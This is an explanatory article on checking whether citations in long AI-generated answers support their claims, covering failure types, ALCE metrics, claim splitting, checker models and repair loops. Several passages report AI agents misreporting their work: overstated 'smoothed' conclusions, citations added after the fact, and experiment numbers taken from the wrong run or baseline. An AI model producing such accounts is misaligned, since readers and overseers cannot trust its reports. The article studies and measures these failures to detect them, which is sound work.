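# Checking claims against their cited sources while a model writes a long answer, and whether it makes the citations more faithful

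## What a cited answer is and when its citations are faithful

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. It can answer a factual question from information stored in its parameters during training, but then nobody can trace where a statement came from, and some statements will be false. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) partly addresses this problem. The system searches for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

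In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note that RAG alone does not refer readers to the system's documents, which takes a further mechanism. In 62% of the studies they surveyed, that mechanism is the inline citation, a marker directly after the statement it should support.

A short answer may need only one citation marker, but a long-form answer, which can run from a paragraph to a report of many pages, may need dozens. The longest answers come from deep research agents, systems that search, read and search again before they write. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that, on one set of research questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent gave 113 web addresses per answer and OpenAI's gave 41. Few readers will open 113 links,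 so a verification loop has the system check the citations instead. A program compares each claim with its cited source, and the system then acts on the claims that fail.

The writer is the language model that drafts the answer. A claim is a statement in the answer that a reader could check on its own, and one sentence may contain several. The checker is the model or rule that decides, during drafting, whether a cited text supports a claim. The judge is the model or person that scores the finished answer.

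### Four ways to fail

Sometimes the cited source does not exist. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses cited by ten commercial models and agents, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead. Between 3% and 13% were also missing from the archive, which suggests that the model made them up. The archive has gaps, so this count will include some real pages that later disappeared. The problem is fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three large models a small link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

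A working link can also lead to the wrong paper. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, examined 4,863 citations that three freely downloadable models produced while working on unsolved biomedical questions. The models had invented only 0.7% of them. Of the citations to real papers, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim according to one judge model, and 10.6% according to another. One answer put vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91%, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Jeong hypothesizes that such a citation does more harm than an invented one, because a reader who follows it finds a real paper.

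A citation can support its claim and still misreport where the claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization. The answer looks the same as one taken from the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one citation in seven is post-rationalized on Wikipedia-based questions.

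Some claims have no citation at all. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a writer model was asked how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", its answer to the question. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a writer small enough to run on a laptop and found that it left between 51% and 64% of its sentences uncited, though presumably not all of them needed a source.

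A claim can be faithful to its cited source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the judge therefore gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and may not use evidence from outside the cited source to justify a bad citation. A loop that checks claims only against their cited sources will miss errors copied accurately from those sources.

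### What "faithful" measures

Papers use "faithfulness" for two different properties. One is the support rate:

support rate = cited claims that their sources support ÷ all cited claims

Chaganti calls this "cited claim faithfulness". The other property is source reliance, or whether the writer drew the claim from the source it cites, and Khan and Bhuyan call that "citation faithfulness". Wallat and colleagues include both in their definition, under which a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the writer wrote. There is at least one other usage, in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), where annotators judge whether a sentence is faithful to the notes and plans that other parts of a research system passed to the writer, and whether it is correctly cited. Citation faithfulness is a reasonable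 general term for support and reliance together, but a number should be labelled with the property it measures.

A source can support a claim even if the writer didn't rely on it, as in the Berlin example. A writer can also rely on a source but misstate what it says, so that the source doesn't support the claim. To measure support, a judge needs only the claim and the source. To measure reliance, an experimenter typically has to change what the writer saw and run the model again, which is one reason most published figures are about support.

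### Recall and precision in ALCE

Much of this field scores support using the method from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Their benchmark, ALCE, takes 1,000 questions from each of three question-answering datasets. A system must find 100-word passages in a large collection, write an answer, and cite up to three passages per statement. In the two long-form datasets, a statement is a sentence.

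An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) does the judging. This is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the text entails statement s, and 0 if it does not. Let C be the set of passages that s cites, and c any one of them. Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

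c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Citation recall is the average of the first score over all statements, and citation precision is the average of the last score over all citations. Some papers combine them into citation F1, their harmonic mean. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

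The rule for irrelevant citations is lenient enough to count two passages as good when each proves the statement by itself, because people often cite more than they need. It also counts both when they prove the statement only together. The rule goes wrong when one passage proves the whole statement and another proves half of it. The second scores 0 because it is not sufficient alone and the first is sufficient without it, whereas a human rater would have given the second credit for partial support. Recall can also be harsh, because a sentence that makes two claims scores 0 if only one of them is well sourced.

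Gao and colleagues compared these scores with human verdicts. The automatic score agreed with the raters on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. The averages were also close, with one exception. When the system wrote four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall, the kept answers on one dataset averaged 83.9 on the automatic score but 79.3 from human raters. The human score was still higher than without the selection, so the selection helped, but the automatic score was too high for the answers it had been used to select. For this reason, answers should be evaluated with a different scorer from the one used to select them.

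A system can also get high citation scores without giving a good answer. Gao and colleagues report that a system that returns the top search result as its answer, and cites that same result, scores almost perfectly on both citation measures. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness as well.

### One answer, ten claims

ALCE's measures take the cited passages as they come. They leave open whether the answer cites the sources that matter. If somebody has drawn up a list of sources that a good answer ought to cite, two more measures become possible:

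source coverage = listed sources that the answer cites ÷ all listed sources

trustworthy coverage = support rate × source coverage

Chaganti uses both, and calls the first of them "citation recall", which invites confusion with ALCE's measure of the same name.

Suppose someone asks why the fictional town of Aldmouth closed its harbour bridge, and a writer answers in ten sentences with one claim each. The answer cites A, a news report; B, a town history; C, a traffic survey; D, an inspection report; E, an engineering handbook; and X, an article that was never published. An expert has listed five sources the answer should cite: C, D and three the writer never found.

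| No. | Claim | Cites | Do the sources support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge closed in March 2021 | A | Yes |
| 2 | It had stood for 94 years | A, B | Yes, but only together: A has the closing date, B the opening date |
| 3 | Salt air makes steel rust faster | E | Yes, though the writer knew this already and added E afterwards |
| 4 | Inspectors found cracks in two girders | D, B | Yes, D alone; B has nothing on it |
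| 5 | Ring-road traffic then rose by a third | C | No, C gives a tenth |
| 6 | Overweight lorries caused the cracks | D | No, the inspectors wrote "may have contributed" |
| 7 | Most residents want a new bridge | X | No, X does not exist |
| 8 | Coastal steel bridges need frequent repainting | E | Yes |
| 9 | A ferry now carries pedestrians | none | – |
| 10 | The bridge will reopen in 2028 | none | – |

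Eight claims carry a total of ten citations. Both citations for claim 2 count as precise, since the claim is no longer supported if either one is removed. The citation of B for claim 4 is irrelevant. The last column of the next table gives the same measures after a loop has simply deleted claims 5, 6 and 7.

| Measure | In the draft | Value | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support rate | 5 of 8 cited claims | 0.63 | 1.00 |
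| Citation recall (ALCE) | 5 of 10 claims | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Citation precision (ALCE) | 6 of 10 citations | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Citation F1 | from the two above | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Uncited claim rate | 2 of 10 claims | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Source coverage | 2 of 5 listed sources | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Trustworthy coverage | 0.625 × 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Deletion raises the support rate to 100% without adding any supported claims. Removing claim 5 also removes the traffic survey from the answer, so source coverage halves and trustworthy coverage falls. None of the measures reflects the problem with claim 3. Four of the five supported claims would pass on source reliance, but no one could tell that from the text.

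Trustworthy coverage is open to objection because multiplying two averages does not ensure that the listed sources are the ones behind the supported claims. In the draft, only D, one of the five listed sources, backs a claim that holds up. A stricter measure that counted only such sources would give 0.20 both before and after deletion, because the reader loses only a misreported survey.

Still, the support rate has to be read alongside some measure of coverage. In one of Chaganti's comparisons, the writer saw only the first 400 characters of each source. Its support rate was 0.45 when it worked from papers that a search had found and 0.37 when it worked from the papers on the list. But it cited only 40% of the listed papers in the first case, against 63% in the second, and its trustworthy coverage was lower with the search (0.18) than with the list (0.23). *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark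 of Chinese legal research reports, shows a similar pattern across systems. Those that supplied richer legal evidence tended to have less trustworthy citations (a correlation of −0.92), and a report could look trustworthy by citing very little.

### How often working links fail their claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model ran as an agent with web search and wrote a report with inline citations. A parser that uses no language model then split the report into sentences and paired each with its citations. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The team fetched every cited page and gave each pair three yes-or-no scores: whether the link works, whether the page is on the claim's topic, and whether it supports the claim's facts. A judge model gave the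 last two scores, after the team had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

The table has the models with the highest and lowest fact scores from each company, and from the open-source group.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
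| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 17% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The median fact score among the eleven closed models was 54%. The citations in their reports nearly always lead to a working page about the right subject, but for a typical model, a little under half the time the page does not support the sentence that cites it. The companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates will have changed.

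The audit's rules probably make its fact scores somewhat strict. The judge scored a pair 0 if the page contradicted the claim, if it lacked the facts, or if the judge was unsure. The parser's backward rule may also link a source to sentences that the writer never meant to attribute to it. This strictness explains most of the gap from Jeong's 15.9%, which counts only citations that don't support the claim at all. Jeong's first judge, working from titles and abstracts, found full support for 37% of the real citations and partial support for another 47%. The two studies therefore found fairly similar shares of fully supported citations, but they treated partially supported ones differently.

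Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make before writing. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that were supported fell from 79% with two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. Scores for whether links worked and pages were on topic stayed above 92% throughout. They attribute the drop in support to information overload, which fits the pattern, though they did not test it against other explanations. An agent that has hardly searched may also make fewer and safer claims. In either case, a loop that checks only whether links work and pages are on topic would pass most of the unsupported claims.

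### The loop in outline

A loop that checks whether sources support the claims citing them has five steps. First, it splits the draft into claims. Second, it matches each claim with the text it cites, ideally only the relevant sentences. Third, it checks whether that text supports the claim. *CompareDR* has labels for supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited, which are more useful for repairing claims than a yes or no. Fourth, it repairs claims that failed by dropping them, changing their citations, rewriting them or searching again. Fifth, it stops when every claim passes or it reaches a limit.

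In the Aldmouth answer, a good repair step would change "a third" to "a tenth" in claim 5, restore the inspectors' "may have" in claim 6, and search for sources for claims 9 and 10. It would probably have to drop claim 7.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a working system for summarizing several documents. The system first breaks the source documents into claims, each tied to a word-for-word quotation, and the writer must end every sentence with identifiers that lead back to those quotations. A checker then tests whether the quoted text supports the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. The system allows a fixed number of repairs and drops whatever still fails. Guan notes that the system guarantees that every sentence leads to real source text, because it looks the identifiers up in a stored table, but that it still relies on models that can err to judge whether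 the text supports the sentence.

The check can happen before, during or after writing. Before writing, the system can examine the evidence and pass on only what it finds usable. During writing, it can test each sentence before the writer goes on to the next, so that later claims don't build on an unsupported one. After writing, it can check the finished draft. This works with any writer and lets the checker see the whole answer, but by then the draft may already rely on claims for which no good source exists.

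## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing the checker

A checker gives one verdict on each piece of text it receives, so whoever builds the loop has to decide how large the pieces should be. Whole sentences are the simplest choice because they need no extra model and already carry the citation markers. But if a sentence contains one sound claim and one bad one, a single verdict doesn't show which claim the repair step should fix. The bad claim can also pass because the evidence supports the sound one. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), statements that the splitter had left whole tended to pass when the evidence supported only some of their parts.

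The alternative is to split each sentence into atomic claims, which carry one piece of information each. This multiplies the work, because each claim needs at least one check. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three splitters on the same 200 long answers and got between 5,198 and 10,686 claims, or 26 to 53 per answer.

Splitting can also remove the words that made a claim true. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The splitter RefChecker turns this into several facts, including "France has a population of 64.5 million." A source that counts the overseas departments would contradict that fact, even though the original sentence was right. VeriScore, another splitter, keeps the year and the exclusion inside one claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. TriQua keeps the population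 figure as the core, attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, and has the checker mark which component is wrong. This suits a loop well because correcting a year is a much smaller repair than dropping a population figure.

A claim also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "it closed two years later" without knowing what closed and what happened two years earlier. The splitter therefore replaces pronouns with names, "the town" with the town's name, and "last year" with a date, which researchers call decontextualization. A model guesses each replacement, and a wrong guess adds something to the claim that the writer never wrote.

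Liu and colleagues had a large model judge whether each split claim made sense alone and whether the original answer supported it. On the 200 long answers, 98.0% of VeriScore's claims made sense alone, against 95.4% of TriQua's. But the original answers supported only 97.0% of VeriScore's claims, against 98.5% of TriQua's, and the researchers found examples where VeriScore had added details that the answer didn't contain. At 53 claims per answer, a 3% error rate means one or two claims per answer that the writer did not make.

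### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

The evidence on splitting is mixed, and its effect seems to depend largely on the length of the text. On short claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues got the best results without splitting. The unsplit check scored 86.2 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall), against 85.9 with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. With a smaller model, the gap to TriQua grew to four points. Splitting did worse mainly because a claim failed if any of its parts failed, so the checker rejected more claims that the evidence supported. For example, if a checker passes 80% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a sentence with three supported claims passes in full only 51% of the time (0.8³).

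Splitting helps more with longer texts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that splits each claim into parts, has two or three models check them, and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. On news summaries of several sentences, the system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. The system got 15 summaries right that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, though, the system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the single model accepted 88%. The system rejected fair paraphrases and claims that were missing only trivial details.

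*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. With coarse evidence or noisy verdicts, it made no difference or did harm. *ElementCheck* (2026) instead leaves the sentence whole and checks factual elements inside it. For cited answers, it probably makes sense to split sentences that make several separate claims, especially if they cite several sources, and to leave short ones whole.

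Sentences that only reason from earlier ones, such as "Therefore, the statement is incorrect", don't need checking. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that answer questions about video and audio, filters out such sentences first. The best model tested for this filtering had a balanced accuracy of 84% against human labels, so the filter will sometimes drop a sentence that needed checking.

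### Preparing the cited text

After a sentence is split into claims, each claim must be matched to a source. Wan and colleagues assign every claim all the citations in its sentence. Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, use a model to find the shortest part of the sentence that expresses the claim, then assign the claim only the citation nearest to that part. If two citations are equally near, they choose the one that comes after, since people usually cite a fact after stating it. Assigning all the citations works better when a citation is oddly placed, but it can let a claim pass the check because of a source that the writer cited for something else.

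The source is often too long for the checker. Cao and Wang use an entailment model built for short passages, so they cut each document into 256-token chunks (a token is a word or part of a word), score the claim against every chunk, and keep the highest score.

One weakness of this rule is that every extra chunk gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. If the checker wrongly passed a claim on 2% of chunks, and its errors were independent, it would let through 33% of unsupported claims on a page of 20 chunks (1 − 0.98²⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because most chunks of a page have nothing to do with the claim, but the risk is still a reason to set the passing threshold using whole pages rather than single passages.

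The other weakness is that the evidence for a claim may be in two places, like the two dates behind the Aldmouth bridge's 94 years, so that no single chunk supports it. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem as ALCE does, by testing each claim against all its citations together. A loop can easily combine the two methods by taking the best chunk from each cited source, joining them, and testing the claim against the result.

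Joining everything in full would be simpler, but long texts are harder to check. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests, a fast model's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more. The short and long sources come mostly from different datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop.

### A sentence worked through

Suppose the Aldmouth writer had put two of its claims into one sentence: "Overweight lorries cracked two of its girders (D), and after it closed, ring-road traffic rose by a third (C)." Suppose also that the traffic survey, C, covers the year from the closure in March 2021 and records a rise of a tenth on the ring road and a fall of a third in the town centre. The splitter restores the names and produces three claims.

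| Claim after splitting | What the source has | Right verdict | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two girders of the Aldmouth harbour bridge cracked | Inspectors found cracks in two girders (D) | Supported | None |
| Overweight lorries caused the cracks | Lorries "may have contributed" (D) | Partial | The checker passes it because D connects lorries with the cracks |
| Traffic on the Aldmouth ring road rose by a third after the bridge closed | A rise of a tenth there, and a fall of a third in the centre (C) | Contradicted | The checker passes it because "a third" is in the right passage |

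A checker given the whole sentence should reject it, but the verdict would not show that the cracks were real. Splitting the sentence shows this, but it could also have introduced an error. If the splitter had expanded "after it closed" to "in 2021", the claim would have covered the wrong period. The survey ran until March 2022, so a strict checker might then have rejected even the correct figure of a tenth.

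### Smoothed claims

The lorry claim is an example of what *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion that has some support in the body of evidence it is drawn from but is stronger or broader than that evidence as a whole warrants.

To measure smoothing, they extract the main conclusions from a report and run two agents over all the documents it cites. One agent looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other looks for anything that limits or contradicts it. The system groups the findings by topic to put evidence for and against the same point together. A judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, where 3 counts as material smoothing and 4 as severe. The table shows the results for the largest of their four sets of questions.

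| System | Scores of 3 or more | Scores of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

These shares may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and the judge's score was within one point of the first annotator's on 93% of them. But the first annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages.

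Singha Roy and colleagues describe three common patterns. Some claims combine separate results into a conclusion that nobody tested, such as that three ways of cutting a model's running costs will work together. Others extend a result beyond the conditions in which it held. The rest present an open question as settled. For example, one report said a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem when the evidence showed only that it eases the problem.

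A yes-or-no check is poorly suited to catching omitted limits, because each cited source may support the claim in some respect while the limits are in another paragraph or another source. A label for partial support, like the one in *CompareDR*, helps only if the checker sees the limiting text, so it makes sense for the checker to look for passages that narrow the claim as well as passages that back it.

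The writing models often hadn't seen the limits. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets (median length 585 characters). Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. A checker that reads only the snippet the writing model used will miss the same limits, so it needs the full page.

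A model may not need the full text of the cited documents to revise its report. In another test, Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using either the full documents or only the quotations that the two agents had extracted. On an expert-written scoring guide, the quotations raised Luna's score by 4.4 points and Sonnet's by 12.0. The full documents, five to ten times as long, raised them by 4.1 and 9.7.

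### Real numbers in the wrong place

The traffic claim has a different fault. "A third" is a real figure from the right survey, but it describes another part of town. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for this kind of error in research papers written by AI agents. They traced 211 reported results back to the files that the agents' own experiments had produced. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were missing altogether. The sample over-represented well-supported claims, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated the misattributed share at 81%.

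Some of the agents reported a standard deviation as an error score, the baseline's result as the new method's, or a single run as an average over three. In one paper, the only match for a multiplier of 1.57 was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

The obvious automatic test, searching the source for the number, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when it was given the same evidence as the human annotators, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers.

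Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that uses no language model. It finds every entry in the files that rounds to the reported number, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either × words around the number)

A number's best match must score at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers and accepts the original only if it scores higher than all of them. In one case, the number 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker correctly rejected the number.

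The checker accepted 85 numbers, of which 78 were correctly attributed. But it accepted only about half of the correctly attributed numbers in the sample, and most of the numbers it didn't accept were also correctly attributed. A loop that deleted everything this checker failed to confirm would therefore remove many correctly attributed numbers.

These numbers came from experiment files, not cited documents, so the 81% may not apply to cited answers. The same mistake could easily occur there, since a source with a table of results contains many figures that could be confused. A similar comparison using column headings and nearby words might catch some of the errors, though numbers are labeled less consistently in prose than in a results file.

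### Types of checker

Entailment models are the oldest type of checker. Gao and colleagues used one called TRUE to compute ALCE's scores, and Cao and Wang also use it. TRUE has 11 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. DeBERTa, which researchers often train for entailment, has well under one billion, so it takes much less compute to run.

MiniCheck is a small model trained to check claims against source text. The code released with *MiniCheck* (Tang, 2024) includes versions built on DeBERTa and on Flan-T5, a Google language model, so MiniCheck differs from older entailment models mainly in its training data. GPT-4 wrote realistic but difficult factual errors, and training on them taught the small model to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by Wizwand, the version with 770 million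 parameters performs at GPT-4's level for a four-hundredth of the cost. MiniCheck returns a probability along with its verdict, so a builder can make the loop stricter by raising the probability a claim needs to pass.

HHEM, made by Vectara, is another small classifier. It estimates whether a summary is supported by its source, and is best known for scoring models on a public leaderboard. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on the October 2026 leaderboard.

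In 2026 several companies released what they call decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The largest checker option is a general-purpose model that is given the claim and the source and asked for a verdict.

The usual comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with 29,320 human-labelled test claims. As LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains, the checker receives a statement and a source text, and has to decide whether the text logically supports the statement. Finding the right text is not part of the test. The score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines in a form equivalent to this:

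balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

A checker that passes everything scores 50%.

| Checker | Type | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck | small, trained | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | small, trained | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Nimble-v4 | decision model | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| Clef | decision model | 27 billion | 79.0% |
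| Nimble-v4-max | decision model | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | not public | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general-purpose | not public | 77.2% |
| Unnamed 2026 frontier model | general-purpose | not public | 79.6% (on a tenth of the claims) |
| GauntletScore | three models combined | not public | 79.5% |

The figures for ThinknCheck and the two older general-purpose models are from *ThinknCheck* (2026), and those for the decision models, the frontier model and GauntletScore are from Hobbs and Hinson. They list no score for TRUE or HHEM.

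Model size makes little difference here. A model with one billion parameters scores within two points of the best systems, and two points is about the width of GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Liu and colleagues read 50 mistakes on a related benchmark and found that flawed or ambiguous human labels were one of the two main causes. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

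The overall scores hide poor results on some kinds of text. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, which is no better than chance, and 64.7% for its own model. Anyone checking answers about biomedical papers should test the checker on a few hundred labeled claims from such answers.

Checkers with similar scores can also differ in the mistakes they make. The frontier model passed 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones. One of the decision models in GauntletScore passed 89.5% of supported claims but caught only 67.8% of unsupported ones. On claims from generative search engines, the dataset closest to a cited web answer, that model passed 92% of supported claims and caught 55% of unsupported ones.

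A loop can save money by using a frontier model only when necessary. In GauntletScore, two fast models read every claim, and the system skips the frontier model if both confidently find support. This settled a fifth of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a system that combines ten open models of four to nine billion parameters. Its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a frontier judge's, but it cost a sixty-fourth as much to run.

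### CaLM: a small model checks a large one

The model that writes the answer can also check it, which avoids setting up a second model, but small models correct themselves poorly. *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares self-checking with using a smaller model as the checker.

Their reason for choosing a small model is that it knows less. They gave models of different sizes three sets of documents, in which 27%, 56% and 78% of the needed answers appeared. Within each family, the smaller models usually gained more as the documents improved, which suggests that they relied on them more. If a small model can reach the writer's answer from the cited documents alone, those documents probably contain it. CaLM works in five steps:

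1. A search engine returns a ranked list of passages.
2. The writer reads the first five and drafts an answer with citations.
3. The small model answers the same question using only the passages that the writer cited.
4. The system compares the two answers by counting shared word pairs (a measure called ROUGE-2). If they overlap enough, it accepts the draft.
5. Otherwise it keeps the statements and passages on which the answers agree, adds new passages from the list, and asks the writer to complete the draft. It stops after four rounds.

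The table compares CaLM with a single draft from the same writer, using ALCE's citation measures. Text-unicorn is a large Google model. ELI5 has open-ended questions, ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. The ASQA and QAMPARI figures come from runs with the better of two search engines.

| Questions | Writer | Citation precision | Citation recall |
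|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | text-unicorn | 35.4 → 46.3 | 32.1 → 43.6 |
| ELI5 | GPT-3.5 | 44.6 → 46.6 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| QAMPARI | text-unicorn | 25.5 → 28.5 | 25.2 → 28.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-3.5 | 21.8 → 25.2 | 20.8 → 24.4 |
| ASQA | text-unicorn | 69.4 → 70.6 | 68.0 → 72.4 |
| ASQA | GPT-3.5 | 73.1 → 72.6 | 77.9 → 78.0 |

Hsu and colleagues emphasize an average that combines citation quality with correctness and, on ELI5 and ASQA, fluency. For GPT-3.5 on ASQA, that average rose by 2.8 points, mostly because of fluency, while citation quality hardly changed.

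With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the average on QAMPARI was 19.8 without a check, 22.0 when GPT-3.5 checked itself, 22.9 with a 70-billion-parameter checker and 23.7 with a 13-billion-parameter one. With text-unicorn as the writer, the 13-billion-parameter checker was again best, but it beat self-checking by only 0.3 points. These results modestly favor a separate small checker, but they come from 2023 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

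The checker's input mattered more. When the checker received all the passages the writer had, instead of only the cited ones, text-unicorn's citation precision was 25.2 and its recall 25.7, almost exactly its scores with no check. So the improvement in citations depended on giving the checker only the cited passages.

CaLM probably does little to catch smoothing or misattributed numbers, because two answers can share most of their word pairs even if one has "caused" where the other has "may have contributed to", or "a third" where the other has "a tenth". And if both models make the same mistake, the system will accept it.

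### What dropping failed claims does

The accuracy of a checker determines how much a loop can achieve by deletion alone. Let p be the draft's support rate. The checker passes a share s of the supported claims and, by mistake, a share f of the unsupported ones. In a draft of N cited claims, pN are supported, and psN of those survive. Of the (1 − p)N unsupported claims, (1 − p)fN survive. So:

share of claims left = ps + (1 − p)f

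new support rate = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 44% of the claims are supported before checking (p = 0.44), close to the 45% that Chaganti measured for a small model writing from search results. If the checker keeps 80% of the supported claims (s = 0.8) and 20% of the unsupported ones (f = 0.2), about what the frontier model achieved, the final answer retains 46% of the original claims: 35.2% that are supported and 11.2% that are not. The support rate rises from 44% to 76%, but the checker has removed more than half of the claims, including a fifth of the supported ones.

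The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of supported to unsupported claims. Deletion multiplies the odds by s/f. Balanced accuracy doesn't determine s/f. A checker with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has the same balanced accuracy as one with s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, but the first multiplies the odds by three and the second by seven. The next table applies measured values of s and f to a draft with p = 0.44.

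| Checker and test | s | f | New support rate | Claims left | Supported claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, LLM-AggreFact sample | 0.797 | 0.205 | 0.75 | 47% | 20% |
| Fast decision model, same sample | 0.895 | 0.322 | 0.69 | 57% | 11% |
| Fast decision model, search-engine answers | 0.919 | 0.448 | 0.62 | 66% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, agents' numbers | 0.950 | 0.358 | 0.68 | 62% | 5% |
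| Word-matching checker, agents' numbers | 0.494 | 0.132 | 0.75 | 29% | 51% |

The frontier model and the word-matching checker would give the same support rate, but the word-matching checker would leave a much shorter answer. The comparison is rough because the two checked different kinds of claims.

If a checker gives the same verdicts each time, running it again won't help, but adding a second checker with different weaknesses can. On 129 of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' numerical claims, their word-matching checker accepted 57, six of them wrongly. Opus 5.5 also accepted 52 of those 57, only one of them wrongly. Requiring both to agree therefore removed five of the six errors without losing any more sound claims.

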